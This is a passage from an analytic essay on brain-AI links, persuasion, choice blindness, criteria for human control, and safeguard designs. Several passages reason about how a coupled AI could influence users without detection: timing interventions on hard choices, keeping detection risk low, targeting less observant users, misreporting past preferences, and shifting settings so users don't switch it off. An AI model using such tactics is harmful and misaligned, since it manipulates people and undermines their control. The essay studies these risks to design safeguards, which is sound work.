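| 90% | 33 points |
| 100% | 39 points |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the baseline matters. A decoder that is right 90% of the time adds 18 points compared with guessing. But if the AI can already judge the traveller's reactions correctly 75% of the time from what the traveller says, a headset that raises its accuracy to 90% adds only 8 points. The AI could also ask what the traveller looks for in a hotel.

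The example probably overstates the benefit of tailoring, because it assumes that a wrong guess makes a message no less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that personalised messages beat generic ones in one study but not in another. Messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If a bad match reduces persuasion by twice as much as a good match increases it, tailoring helps only when the decoder is right more than two thirds of the time, so an AI with a 65% accurate decoder would do better with generic messages.

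The AI could judge a person's reactions more accurately over time. If its decoder were right 65% of the time, testing the same selling point nine times and going with the majority of the readings would give the right answer about 83% of the time. Rosenberg expects platforms to keep such records to learn which tactics work on each person. However, the 83% figure assumes that the decoder's mistakes are independent. If the traveller always frowns at screens and the decoder always mistakes that for boredom, more readings won't correct the error.

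### A test with heart rate and pupils

Scangos's implant and Shibata's neurofeedback with faces both used brain signals to change feelings, but neither used arguments to persuade anyone. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put a persuasive chatbot in a feedback loop with the listener's heart rate and pupil size, but they did not measure brain activity.

The study's 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and had four spoken conversations each. In every conversation, GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the participant held, on subjects such as education or social media. In two of the four, it also received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. It had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about this only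 halfway through.

While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's in 25 of 47 cases with sensing and 12 of 46 without. With sensing, they moved 0.57 points further on average, on a seven-point scale.

On a 100-point scale, that difference is about 9.5 points, more than twenty times the average gain from personalisation in the 2025 experiments. Such a large difference in so small a study is a reason for caution. The margin of error runs from about 1 point to 18, so the true effect could be quite small.

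The bigger problem is that when Wei and colleagues turned off the sensing, they also removed the instructions to think about the person's state and adapt. With sensing on, 68% of the chatbot's replies in an average conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. People may simply have found the chatbot more convincing when it asked questions less often.

In a preliminary test, four researchers compared replies without knowing how the chatbot had produced them. They saw signs that it was adapting to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when it had both signals and instructions, but in only 15% when it had instructions alone. The signals therefore changed what the chatbot said, but the test doesn't show that it read anyone's emotions correctly, because random numbers labelled as heart rate might have produced equally emotional replies.

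A better experiment would give every chatbot the same instructions, but feed some of them the user's own brain signals and others signals recorded from a different person. If the chatbots with the user's own signals were more persuasive, the likely reason would be that they read the user accurately. The same design would work with EEG, and it could include a chatbot that receives only camera footage and the user's words.

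Such an experiment would have to be large. If a headset made an openly persuasive conversation one tenth more effective, the gain would be 0.036 standard deviations, going by the result from Velez and colleagues. A study comparing separate groups would need about 12,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few laboratories could fit EEG caps on that many volunteers, but Conduit has already recorded thousands of people wearing helmets while they talked to a language model. A company that collects data on that scale could discover a gain this small long before academic researchers did.

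## Whether a person would notice the influence

Even a small gain in persuasion is more valuable if the person being persuaded never finds out. Premise 3 is that people could not reliably notice or resist influence through a neural link. The results described so far are mixed. Fernández's blind volunteer learned to tell her implant's flashes from her own, but people in decoded neurofeedback experiments couldn't say what they had been trained to do. More worryingly, people might notice the effects of the influence but mistake them for their own decisions. When someone sincerely gives a false explanation of their own action or choice, psychologists call it confabulation.

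### The patient who was looking for slippers

Delgado describes a patient with an electrode in the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres connecting the cortex with structures below it. When Delgado switched on the current, the patient's head turned and the body slowly followed, as if the patient were searching for something. Delgado repeated this six times over two days. Asked "What are you doing?", the patient always gave an ordinary reason, such as "I am looking for my slippers" or "I heard a noise", and considered the movements spontaneous.

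Delgado wasn't sure that this was confabulation. The current might have made the patient hallucinate something, such as a noise, and turn to investigate it. In that case the explanation was more or less accurate. Either way, the patient didn't notice that the movement began with the electrode, so premise 3 doesn't depend on which account is right. The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because "What are you doing?" assumes that the patient is doing something. The patient might have answered differently if asked, "Did you do that, or did we?"

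Another of Delgado's patients knew immediately that a movement wasn't his. Current in his left parietal cortex closed his right hand into a fist, and when Delgado asked him to keep his fingers straight, he couldn't. "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," he said. Patients also told Penfield that he had moved their hand. An online psychology text, *brain stimulation*, quotes one woman who said "my leg moved itself".

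The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor told the blog Mindful Hack (2008) that in hundreds of thousands of stimulations, Penfield's patients always knew that the stimulation was being done to them. That can't be true of brain stimulation in general, since Desmurget's patients felt wishes that seemed to be their own. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* suggests that the location of the current matters. Stimulating the primary motor cortex can feel like being moved from outside, while stimulating the supplementary motor area, where the brain prepares movements, can produce movements that patients call their own.

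So people may notice interference most easily when it comes after they would normally have decided to act. To change someone's decision, an AI would have to interfere earlier.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Healthy people without electrodes also explain choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

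People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they mentioned only afterwards, they caught at most 26%. They did no better when the faces looked less alike. They explained the false choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones, and some praised features that only the substituted face had. A few gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as a smile when the face in front of them looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

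Other researchers have since found the same effect with different people and materials. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the face experiment on a computer in Singapore. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose the better of two AI-written answers, as human raters do when they help train chatbots. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate".

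The main challenge comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), which tested the suspicion that people often notice a swap and keep quiet. The study showed people each swapped picture for five seconds, measured their pupils, which widen with surprise, and later asked them to pick out the swaps.

| Study | What people chose between | Swaps noticed at once | Including later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
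| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% of swaps |
| Taya and colleagues | Faces | 17% | 75% of people reported a problem |
| Wu | AI-written answers | 9% | 40% of people showed some awareness |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, first experiment | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% of swaps |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, second experiment | Faces | 60% | 72% of swaps |

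In the first experiment, participants' pupils widened during swaps whether or not they said anything. Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap at the time, yet they could identify most of the swaps afterwards. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for them anyway. So a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone has been fooled, which is another reason to be cautious about Delgado's patient.

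The evidence for hidden detection, which the researchers call conclusive, is strong for the photographs, because people rarely picked out a picture that had not been swapped. It is weaker for faces, where about a quarter of the swaps were never reported, so some of the blindness seems to be real.

An influencer may also need only to stay silent, because someone who notices their implant doing something odd but assumes it is supposed to work that way will go on being influenced. False feedback can change attitudes too. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly reversed some of the political opinions 140 people had just given. Participants corrected only half of the reversals, and their attitudes were still shifted a week later. Taya's participants also came to like the substituted faces more, but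 that effect was gone after about two weeks.

An AI that served as someone's memory could use this method by misreporting what they had preferred last month. But these experiments probably overstate how easily people would notice if an AI changed their preference before they chose. Johansson's participants had made a real choice and could compare it with the photograph in their hand. If stimulation had made them prefer the other face before they chose, there would have been no mismatch to notice.

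### The piano that played itself

Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down after a car crash, had implants that let her play an on-screen piano by imagining the keys. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* quotes her saying that "the keys just automatically hit themselves" and that the piano seemed to know the tune.

Richard Andersen, who led the trial, attributes this to timing. One of Smith's implants was in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to plan actions. The decoder had learned to recognize her brain activity when she was about to play, and it could detect her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to press a key. The note could therefore sound before she made that attempt.

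It is hard to say who played that note. There is good reason to credit Smith, since it came from her brain and matched the tune she wanted. But she hadn't yet tried to play it, and may have had no chance to change her mind. Delgado's patient had the opposite experience, feeling responsible for movements that an electrode caused. Evidently, people can be wrong both when they feel they did something and when they feel they didn't.

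Software could widen the gap by predicting what a user intends. When Smith's brain signal was weak, a program that knew "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" could have filled in notes, and she would have had no obvious way to tell them from the ones she had intended. Synchron has found a signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen, and must decide whether its system should correct such mistakes automatically. Angle, of Paradromics, describes a dial between agency and speed. He wonders whether users who give up some control will feel that the action isn't theirs, or will "begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place".

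Brain activity may partly reflect whether a person feels in control of an action. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes a paralysed man who used an implant to move his own hand and rated how much he felt in control. Activity in his motor cortex varied with his ratings. A device could use such a signal to detect actions that its user did not feel in control of. But if developers rewarded an AI for keeping the user's signal of control high, it might learn to make its own actions feel like the user's.

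People can check words more easily than a sense of control, but they often approve words that don't quite express what they think. One Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak uses the chatbot Grok to suggest and draft his replies. Nita Farahany, one of Bhattacharjee's co-authors, expects such a chatbot to shape how its user thinks, because people absorb what they express into their identity. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 669 people to write about their political opinions and then choose between versions of the text. A pop-up warned them twice that AI might distort their writing, but they still endorsed AI versions as reflecting their views. The researchers conclude that people may accept some distortion in return for clearer prose, and that ignorance of the risk probably doesn't explain their choices.

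Influence by text can also go unnoticed. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people rated manipulative and neutral AI agents as similarly sound and informative. So premise 3, even if true, doesn't by itself make a neural link worse than a chatbot.

### An AI that feels like oneself

Musk would see losing track of where a thought came from as a sign of success. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017), he told Tim Urban that a linked AI could feel like an extra layer of the mind: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Just as people say "I'm hungry" although older parts of the brain produce the hunger, Musk expects someone whose AI solves a problem to think "Aha! I got it". If the AI disagreed with a plan, the argument would feel like ordinary thinking.

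An AI that feels like part of its user is appealing partly for its convenience, since people don't have to consult their own memory as they would an adviser. Musk also hopes that an AI which is part of billions of people will be less likely to turn against them. But feeling united with an AI wouldn't show that it shares the user's goals. niplav calls the comparison with hunger leaky, because the older parts of the brain are not a more intelligent system with different goals from the cortex.

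The warning is that people judge advice partly by who gives it. Suppose an honest adviser recommends 80% of good investments and 20% of bad ones, while an adviser on commission recommends 80% of the good ones and 60% of the bad. If half of all investments are good, a recommendation from the honest adviser is right 80% of the time, and one from the other adviser

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

of the time. A customer who knows about the commission can allow for it. Someone who experiences the same recommendation as their own hunch has no reason to ask who is paying for it.

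People do distrust some of their own thoughts. A shopper may decide against buying biscuits because they suspect the urge comes from hunger, and anyone may doubt a memory. But these doubts concern familiar weaknesses, and they wouldn't lead someone to suspect that a hunch about investments was one that someone else had paid to influence.

It isn't clear that a linked AI would feel like oneself. Urban, who was sympathetic to the idea, reports that it made sense to him one night but that he could no longer grasp it the next day. Smith's piano felt separate from her even while it carried out her intentions. After years of practice, users might stop noticing the boundary between themselves and the AI, but that is still a prediction.

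### Can part of oneself be an outside influence?

If the AI were part of the person, its influence might seem to be just the person making up their own mind. Some philosophers think a mind can extend beyond the brain. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has a failing memory and relies on a notebook. They argued that the notebook's contents can count among his beliefs, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

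Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, gives Otto a brain implant that keeps his calendar in the cloud, and imagines several things going wrong:

- A software update adds public holidays without telling him.
- Otto agrees to a larger update after too little time to understand it. It adds shop opening hours and television suggestions, and he loses track of which plans he stored himself.
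- Another update deletes whatever an algorithm considers clutter.
- A newer device makes connections between his ideas, but stops him from having insights of his own.

Carter thinks all four violate Otto's freedom of thought, even though Otto chose to have the implant. On this account, a belief isn't properly someone's own if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their mental faculties and they can't easily get rid of it. Causing someone to have such a belief violates their freedom of thought, and so does erasing or blocking one of their own thoughts in a way that bypasses their faculties.

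This seems a good answer to the idea that merging removes the problem. Even if the calendar is part of Otto's mind, the company that updates it isn't. Similarly, a false memory planted in his brain would be inside him, but someone else would have put it there. The holidays are a less convincing example, because Otto could presumably delete them.

Carter's test is harder to apply to an AI that reasons. If the AI counts as one of Otto's faculties, a conclusion it reaches hasn't bypassed his faculties, any more than a hunch from his own unconscious has. One could reply that a faculty belongs to Otto only if nobody else can retrain it without his agreement. Ownership would then depend on who controls the system, even if its thoughts felt like his own.

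### When people are likelier to notice

Whether people notice seems to depend partly on how sure they were of their choice. In the first *Restoring sight* experiment, people who were more confident of their choice were more likely to object to a swap. Taya and colleagues found that certainty helped people notice swaps only after they had caught a first one. An AI that chose when to influence its user would therefore do best with decisions the user found difficult, which are also the ones a modest push is most likely to change.

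It is less clear that people notice more swaps when a choice matters to them. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about one swap in ten at the time, whether or not the choice was relevant to them. A chance to win money made no clear difference in the *Restoring sight* experiment either, though the estimate was very imprecise. The material can also affect how often people notice. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people caught 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones.

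Direct questions help people report the influence, and many who had said nothing during these experiments could describe the swaps when asked. People also need to believe that the device might be at fault, since several who kept quiet about a swap assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

The more often an AI intervenes, the more likely the person is to notice. To have an even chance of getting through 100 interventions unnoticed, an AI would have to keep the risk of detection below 0.7% each time. That calculation treats each intervention as an independent risk, which overstates how likely some users are to notice. If everyone in Taya's experiment had been equally observant, about 60% would have caught at least one of the five swaps. Only 37.5% did, so some people were probably much less likely to notice than others, and an AI with millions of users could learn to identify them.

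## What it means for the human to stay the controlling partner

People can mistake an influence for their own decision, so feeling in charge doesn't show that someone is in charge. The controlling partner in a human-AI pair is the one whose own reasons determine what the pair does and whether the link continues. For a person's reasons to determine something, they must make a difference to it. A taxi passenger controls the destination, although the driver does all the steering, because the taxi would go somewhere else if the passenger had a reason to go there.

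The wish must also be the person's own. If a hypnotist has made the passenger want to go to the airport, the hypnotist controls the trip. Users stay in control when an AI convinces them with a good argument, but not when it produces the same wish by stimulating their brains with an electric current. Four other tests of control are easier to apply, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### Stopping the link and approving its actions

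A person can lack control over the link even if they pass the simplest test of control, which is being able to stop it. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman whose implant treats her depression with a self-learning algorithm. She has agreed to stimulation that should work much like her old antidepressants. After several months, the algorithm starts stimulating her brain's reward circuits instead. This averts a depressive episode, but it makes her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. She may be able to turn the device off, but neither she nor her doctor knows how the algorithm has changed the stimulation until the effects appear.

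It also wrongly counts some people as not in control. A gambler might choose an implant that they can't switch off during a craving, because the craving would make them switch it off. They are still in control because they made that choice in advance, for their own reasons.

A stricter test requires the human to approve each action, but approval can be an empty formality. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow the example of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", who approves every action but has very little control.

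Scangos's patient would also fail this test. Her implant delivered up to 300 bursts of current a day, and at that rate she would have had to approve one about every three minutes of a 16-hour day, even though the bursts served a purpose she had chosen. And a device that must act quickly to prevent a seizure can't wait for anyone's permission.

### Following the person's reasons

A third test comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they have "guidance control". First, the process that produces the action must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a person in trouble outside and knows they should help, but can't leave the house, does not meet this condition.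 Second, the process must be the person's own. They must see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for what they do, and they must have good evidence for seeing themselves this way. This second condition is meant to exclude brainwashing and subliminal persuasion.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. They say a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, and its actions can be traced to at least one human who designed or operated it.

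Good results don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, but it did so by detecting snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an assistant might book the hotel its user prefers only because that hotel pays a commission. The user would find out only when they had reason to prefer a different hotel.

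This test is the closest of the four to the definition of a controlling partner, but it is too easy to satisfy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons to be those of designers or lawmakers, so an implant that followed its manufacturer's reasons could pass while its wearer controlled nothing. For a brain link, the reasons have to be the wearer's. Even then, an AI could change the wearer's reasons and then follow them. Fischer and Ravizza's second condition should exclude this, but a wearer who doesn't know about the change may sincerely take responsibility for the altered reasons.

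The test can also be too strict. A conventional stimulator that runs at one setting doesn't respond to reasons from moment to moment, yet a patient who chose it to stop a tremor, and can have it changed, is in control of it. Counting the patient's earlier choice would solve this problem, but an earlier choice can make someone responsible without putting them in control. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink, but that doesn't mean they were in control of the car.

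### Would the person agree if they knew?

Under the fourth test, a person is in control if they would endorse the influence when fully informed. Suppose an AI secretly stimulates someone's brain so that they save more for retirement, and they would thank it if they found out. They are in control by this test, even though the AI made the decision and they only happened to like it.

Someone might instruct a brain-AI link to keep them awake for three nights to finish a novel. They would never have endorsed this if they had known how exhausted they would be and how bad the novel was. But they were still the controlling partner, because the decision was theirs and control includes being able to make bad decisions.

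The test also doesn't specify whether the endorsement must come from the person before or after the link changes them. Someone may approve of the link afterward even though they would not have approved before.

### When the link changes the wish to stop it

A veto protects a person only if the link has not changed what they want to veto. The other three tests have the same problem, because someone whose wishes have changed may also approve actions, give reasons and endorse influences they would once have rejected.

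A brain implant can already impair a patient's judgment about the implant itself. *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation* (Schermer, 2011) describes patients whose stimulators made them manic and who refused to have the settings changed because they didn't realise anything was wrong. Such patients may gamble heavily or drive recklessly. Schermer thinks doctors may step in without consent if a patient is incompetent and causing severe harm, provided the response is proportionate and nothing milder would work. Changing the settings can restore the patient's ability to decide.

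*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* reports a rate of about 4% for hypomania, a milder form of mania, after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Schermer cites rates of 2% to 28% for mania and hypomania after deep brain stimulation (DBS). Doctors can often correct the problem by lowering the stimulation or using a different contact on the electrode, according to *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*.

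A link can weaken a veto without removing it. Suppose someone would switch off a link once it had cost them £1,000, but the link makes every loss feel less painful by a fraction *a*. They will now put up with a loss of

£1,000 ÷ (1 − *a*).

If losses feel half as bad, the person will stop after losing £2,000. If losses feel 90% less bad, they will stop after losing £10,000. If losses don't hurt at all, they will never stop, even though the switch works.

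An AI wouldn't have to intend any of this. If it were rewarded for hours of use, it could drift towards the settings that made people least likely to switch it off.

Even careful doctors can't fully avoid the problem. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens whose neurologist, Matthis Synofzik, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him how he felt at each one. This is a sensible way to choose a setting, but the man gave every answer under the influence of the setting he was judging.

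### The man who was either manic or bedridden

In the best-known case, doctors could at least compare the patient's judgement under different stimulation settings. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years after he began deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, he entered hospital in a manic state that a mood stabiliser didn't relieve. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed.

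At first, some stimulator settings gave the patient both acceptable movement and sound judgement. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the range of these settings shrank as his disease progressed, until none was left. He could then live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

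His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, and he chose to have it on. In line with that choice, he was legally committed to the psychiatric ward.

### Why they asked him with the stimulator off

The doctors needed a competent decision, and he was competent only when the stimulator was off. The law in England and Wales, for example, requires a patient to be able to understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it and communicate a decision. *No going back?* defends asking him with the stimulator off, because he could then make the decision himself. It also discusses the philosopher Laurie Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which is so new and life-changing that it is hard to consent to in advance. This man had an advantage over most people facing such a choice because he had already lived in both states.

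One objection is that the off state also put pressure on him. He was lying in bed with severe symptoms when he had to say whether he wanted them to stop, and he may have decided out of desperation. But his suffering was also relevant to the choice, because through it he knew what life in the nursing home would be like.

Another objection is that the unstimulated self may not be the true one. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* reports that some patients say DBS lets them live more authentically by removing a disease that had held them back. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that this man might have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated when not. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation, not anything the patient said.

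The better rule is to have people make decisions when they are competent, whether that is with the device on or off. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a hypothetical woman with epilepsy, Margaret, whose seizures make complex decisions difficult unless her stimulator is on. She should make those decisions with it on.

That rule can't settle their other imaginary case. Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer, is competent either way. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she doesn't want a demanding operation that might prolong her life. With it off, she feels able to face it. Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to resolve such a conflict:

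- follow the choice she makes in her usual state
- follow her latest choice
- follow her earliest choice
- show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again
- change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states

They don't think any of these is best in every case. The fourth seems the most respectful, because it lets her answer for herself. But the stimulator is always either on or off when she reads her earlier reasons, so she never has a neutral point of view.

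The Dutch patient's case would have been much harder if he had chosen the nursing home while competent and then resisted whenever he was manic. Instead, while he had control, he chose to give most of it up. Like the drunk driver, he was responsible for the state he would be in, but not in control once he was in it. His doctors would have had to make him bedridden again to find out whether he still agreed.

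Switching off some brain links may not restore the person's earlier wishes. Meier and D'Sa point out that memories of the stimulated state remain, and that long use might make some effects permanent. Decoded neurofeedback is a clearer example, since the colour associations Amano's team trained were still present months after the scanner sessions. If an AI has changed someone through learning, we may be unable to ask what they would want without its influence, even after switching it off.

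### A tool, a part of the person or another agent

Tesink and colleagues ask who, if anyone, wrongs patient X when her implant makes her euphoric. Their answer depends on what the implant is.

| What the implant counts as | Who could violate her rights through the new stimulation | What removing it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The people who control it, if they are closely enough involved | Taking away a treatment |
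| A part of her | Nobody, if no outsider is involved | Taking away part of her mind |
| Another agent | The implant itself | Ending another agent's influence |

If it is a tool, the doctor or the designer is the obvious person to hold accountable. But neither chose the new stimulation or knew about it, so perhaps nobody violated her rights, even if someone was negligent.

If an adaptive device is another agent, it resembles a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst and decides during the operation to do something else as well. Patient X's consent to the device wouldn't cover everything it might do. Tesink and colleagues assume that a system can be an agent in this sense if it acts without direct control, interacts with its surroundings and adapts, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't deserve blame. Many philosophers would require more for agency.

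If the implant is part of her, its effects are like an unwelcome memory that comes to mind. They may interfere with her thinking, but people generally hold rights against others, not against themselves. Her right to mental integrity would instead protect the implant from interference by other people. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) discusses a real woman, Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. She came to experience it as inseparable from her ability to act, but after several years its manufacturer ran short of money and made her have it removed. If the implant was part of her mind, removing it interfered with her mind as well as distressing her. Her case also shows that control has to include whether the link continues, because a person doesn't fully control a link that someone else can end.

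The middle row of the table is worrying because the more deeply an AI shapes someone's thoughts, the stronger the case for calling it part of them, and the less protection they have against it. But as with Otto's cloud calendar, a company that can update the device is still an outsider. Tesink and colleagues allow for this, because they assume in their argument about parts that no other person is violating the user's rights.

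They also consider a hybrid, in which the person and the device sometimes act as one agent and sometimes separately. Acting together normally requires each to know what the other intends, but patient X can't know what her implant intends. Goering, Brown and Klein are more optimistic about such partnerships in *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency* (2021). They think users can learn to reflect on how a device affects them, partly by listening to people close to them.

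None of these labels determines who is in control. A person can't control a phobia even though it is part of them, and an employee may do exactly what the boss has reason to want despite being a separate agent. A human could therefore remain the controlling partner even if the AI is much more than a tool.

### Influences nobody chose

Nobody chooses their upbringing, their hormones or the death of a spouse, and all of these can change what a person wants. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert make this point about deep brain stimulation (DBS), comparing its effects on identity with those of divorce and widowhood. The philosopher Walter Glannon, quoted by Tesink and colleagues, goes further, arguing that sharing control of behaviour with a device is not fundamentally different from sharing it with the unconscious processes of a normal brain.

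This is a good reply to anyone who thinks control requires wishes that nothing outside the person has shaped, since by that standard nobody has ever controlled anything. But the definition of a controlling partner requires only that the other partner hasn't changed the person's reasons by bypassing their judgement.

Unlike grief, a linked AI could have an aim and could adjust within seconds when a person resists. Parents and advertisers also have aims and adjust to resistance, so an AI's influence differs from theirs partly in degree. But children eventually leave home and shoppers can walk past a poster, whereas a link may last for life and affect a person's mood when they consider giving it up.

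Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert think the important question is whether patients experience a change as disruptive or as liberating. That test works well for a divorce, but less well for Patient X, who in her euphoria would probably call her new stimulation liberating.

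## Safeguard designs for a coupled brain and AI

Patient X's approval of her euphoria would do little to protect her, because her implant produced it. A coupled AI therefore needs some safeguards that work regardless of what its user wants at the time. Engineers already use a few, researchers have tested others, and several have only been proposed.

### Limiting what the device can do

The simplest safeguard is a read-only link, which has no hardware for stimulation. Today's speech implants work this way. A device survey reproduced in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) lists an early Neuralink design with 3,072 recording channels and no stimulation channels, and a Medtronic device with four of each. No update can make a read-only device send current into the brain, because it has no circuit for doing so. The protection is much weaker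 if the device has a stimulator that software keeps switched off, because an update could switch it on.

A read-only device can't restore touch or sight, or treat depression with electrical current. It also doesn't prevent two kinds of influence. It can be used to reward chosen brain patterns, as in decoded neurofeedback, and it can show an AI how its words are affecting the listener.

A device that has to stimulate the brain can still be limited in where, how strongly and how often it does so. Clinical systems already use such limits. Scangos's patient, for example, received at most 300 bursts a day. The firmest limits are physical. If a circuit can't supply more than a certain current, an attacker who controls the software can't exceed that limit.

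Such limits could prevent the most extreme effects, but 300 bursts would still give an AI 300 chances to brighten someone's mood while a particular flat was on the screen. A random delay of several minutes before each burst would keep the AI from matching bursts to what the person was viewing. This wouldn't work for seizures, which a device has to stop at once, but it might work for depression. If the PRESIDIO trial finds that bursts at fixed times help patients as much as bursts triggered by a brain signal, depression implants could give up precise timing with little loss.

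Limits can also be too strict. The range of acceptable settings for the Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease shrank over the years, so a permanent limit chosen on the day of surgery might later have ruled out every useful setting. But if doctors can raise a limit through software, anyone who steals their password can too. Schroder and colleagues want regulators to require strong authentication for changes to an implant's software and a way to update it without surgery. They note that high-risk medical devices typically last 10 to 30 years, which is a long time for security software to stay adequate.

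### Waiting for a deliberate signal

A BCI can also act only after its user does something deliberate. The commentary *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* describes Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong's distinction between two ways of decoding speech. One reads the motor signals that accompany a deliberate attempt to speak, while the other exposes much more because it reads meaning from brain areas that are active whether or not the person wants to communicate.

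Reading motor signals is less private than researchers had hoped. In 2023, *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* cited evidence that imagined speech produces only weak traces of the movements used in talking. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from the motor cortex of four people with paralysis. Words they said silently produced patterns much like those of words they tried to say aloud, but weaker. In three participants, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up some inner speech. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, a decoder restricted to number words produced rising numbers, although nobody had told the participants to count in words.

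The team tried two remedies. In the first, they trained a decoder on attempted and inner speech, labelling all the inner speech as silence. The decoder then ignored inner speech almost completely and decoded attempted speech as well as before, but only in tests on stored recordings. In the second, the system decoded nothing until the user silently said a chosen keyword, which worked as a password. In live tests with one woman, the system correctly judged 98.75% of the time whether she had said the keyword. At that rate, a system judging 400 silent phrases a day would make about five mistakes, some of which might unlock it by accident.

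Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a similar rule for the robotic arm that might start moving before its user has decided to reach. Early brain activity could make the arm readier to respond, but only a conscious intention could set it in motion. The user would lose some speed because the device would have to wait for that intention. Nancy Smith's piano, for instance, would no longer start playing before she had decided to play.

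This safeguard stops an AI from acting before its user decides, but it does little to stop the AI from influencing the decision. A device that also stimulates the brain might even produce the signal it is supposed to wait for. Desmurget's patients felt a wish to move or talk when current reached their parietal cortex, and a decoder might well have classified that wish as a genuine command.

### Keeping brain signals away from the AI that talks

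If the decoder runs on the implant, or on a small computer the user carries, the device can send out a finished command such as "open messages" without the brain recordings behind it. A company then can't search those recordings later for signs of fear or craving. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) argues that designers should go further and make it a core principle to restrict any inference a task doesn't need. Under that principle, a speech implant could decode words but not estimate whether its user was tired.

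Some implants already process signals themselves, for example to predict seizures, but they have very little electrical power for it. In the survey in Schroder's paper, a device counts as safe only if it uses less than 15 milliwatts, which is far too little for a large language model. None of the seven existing devices in the survey encrypted its data, so data kept on them would not necessarily have been private.

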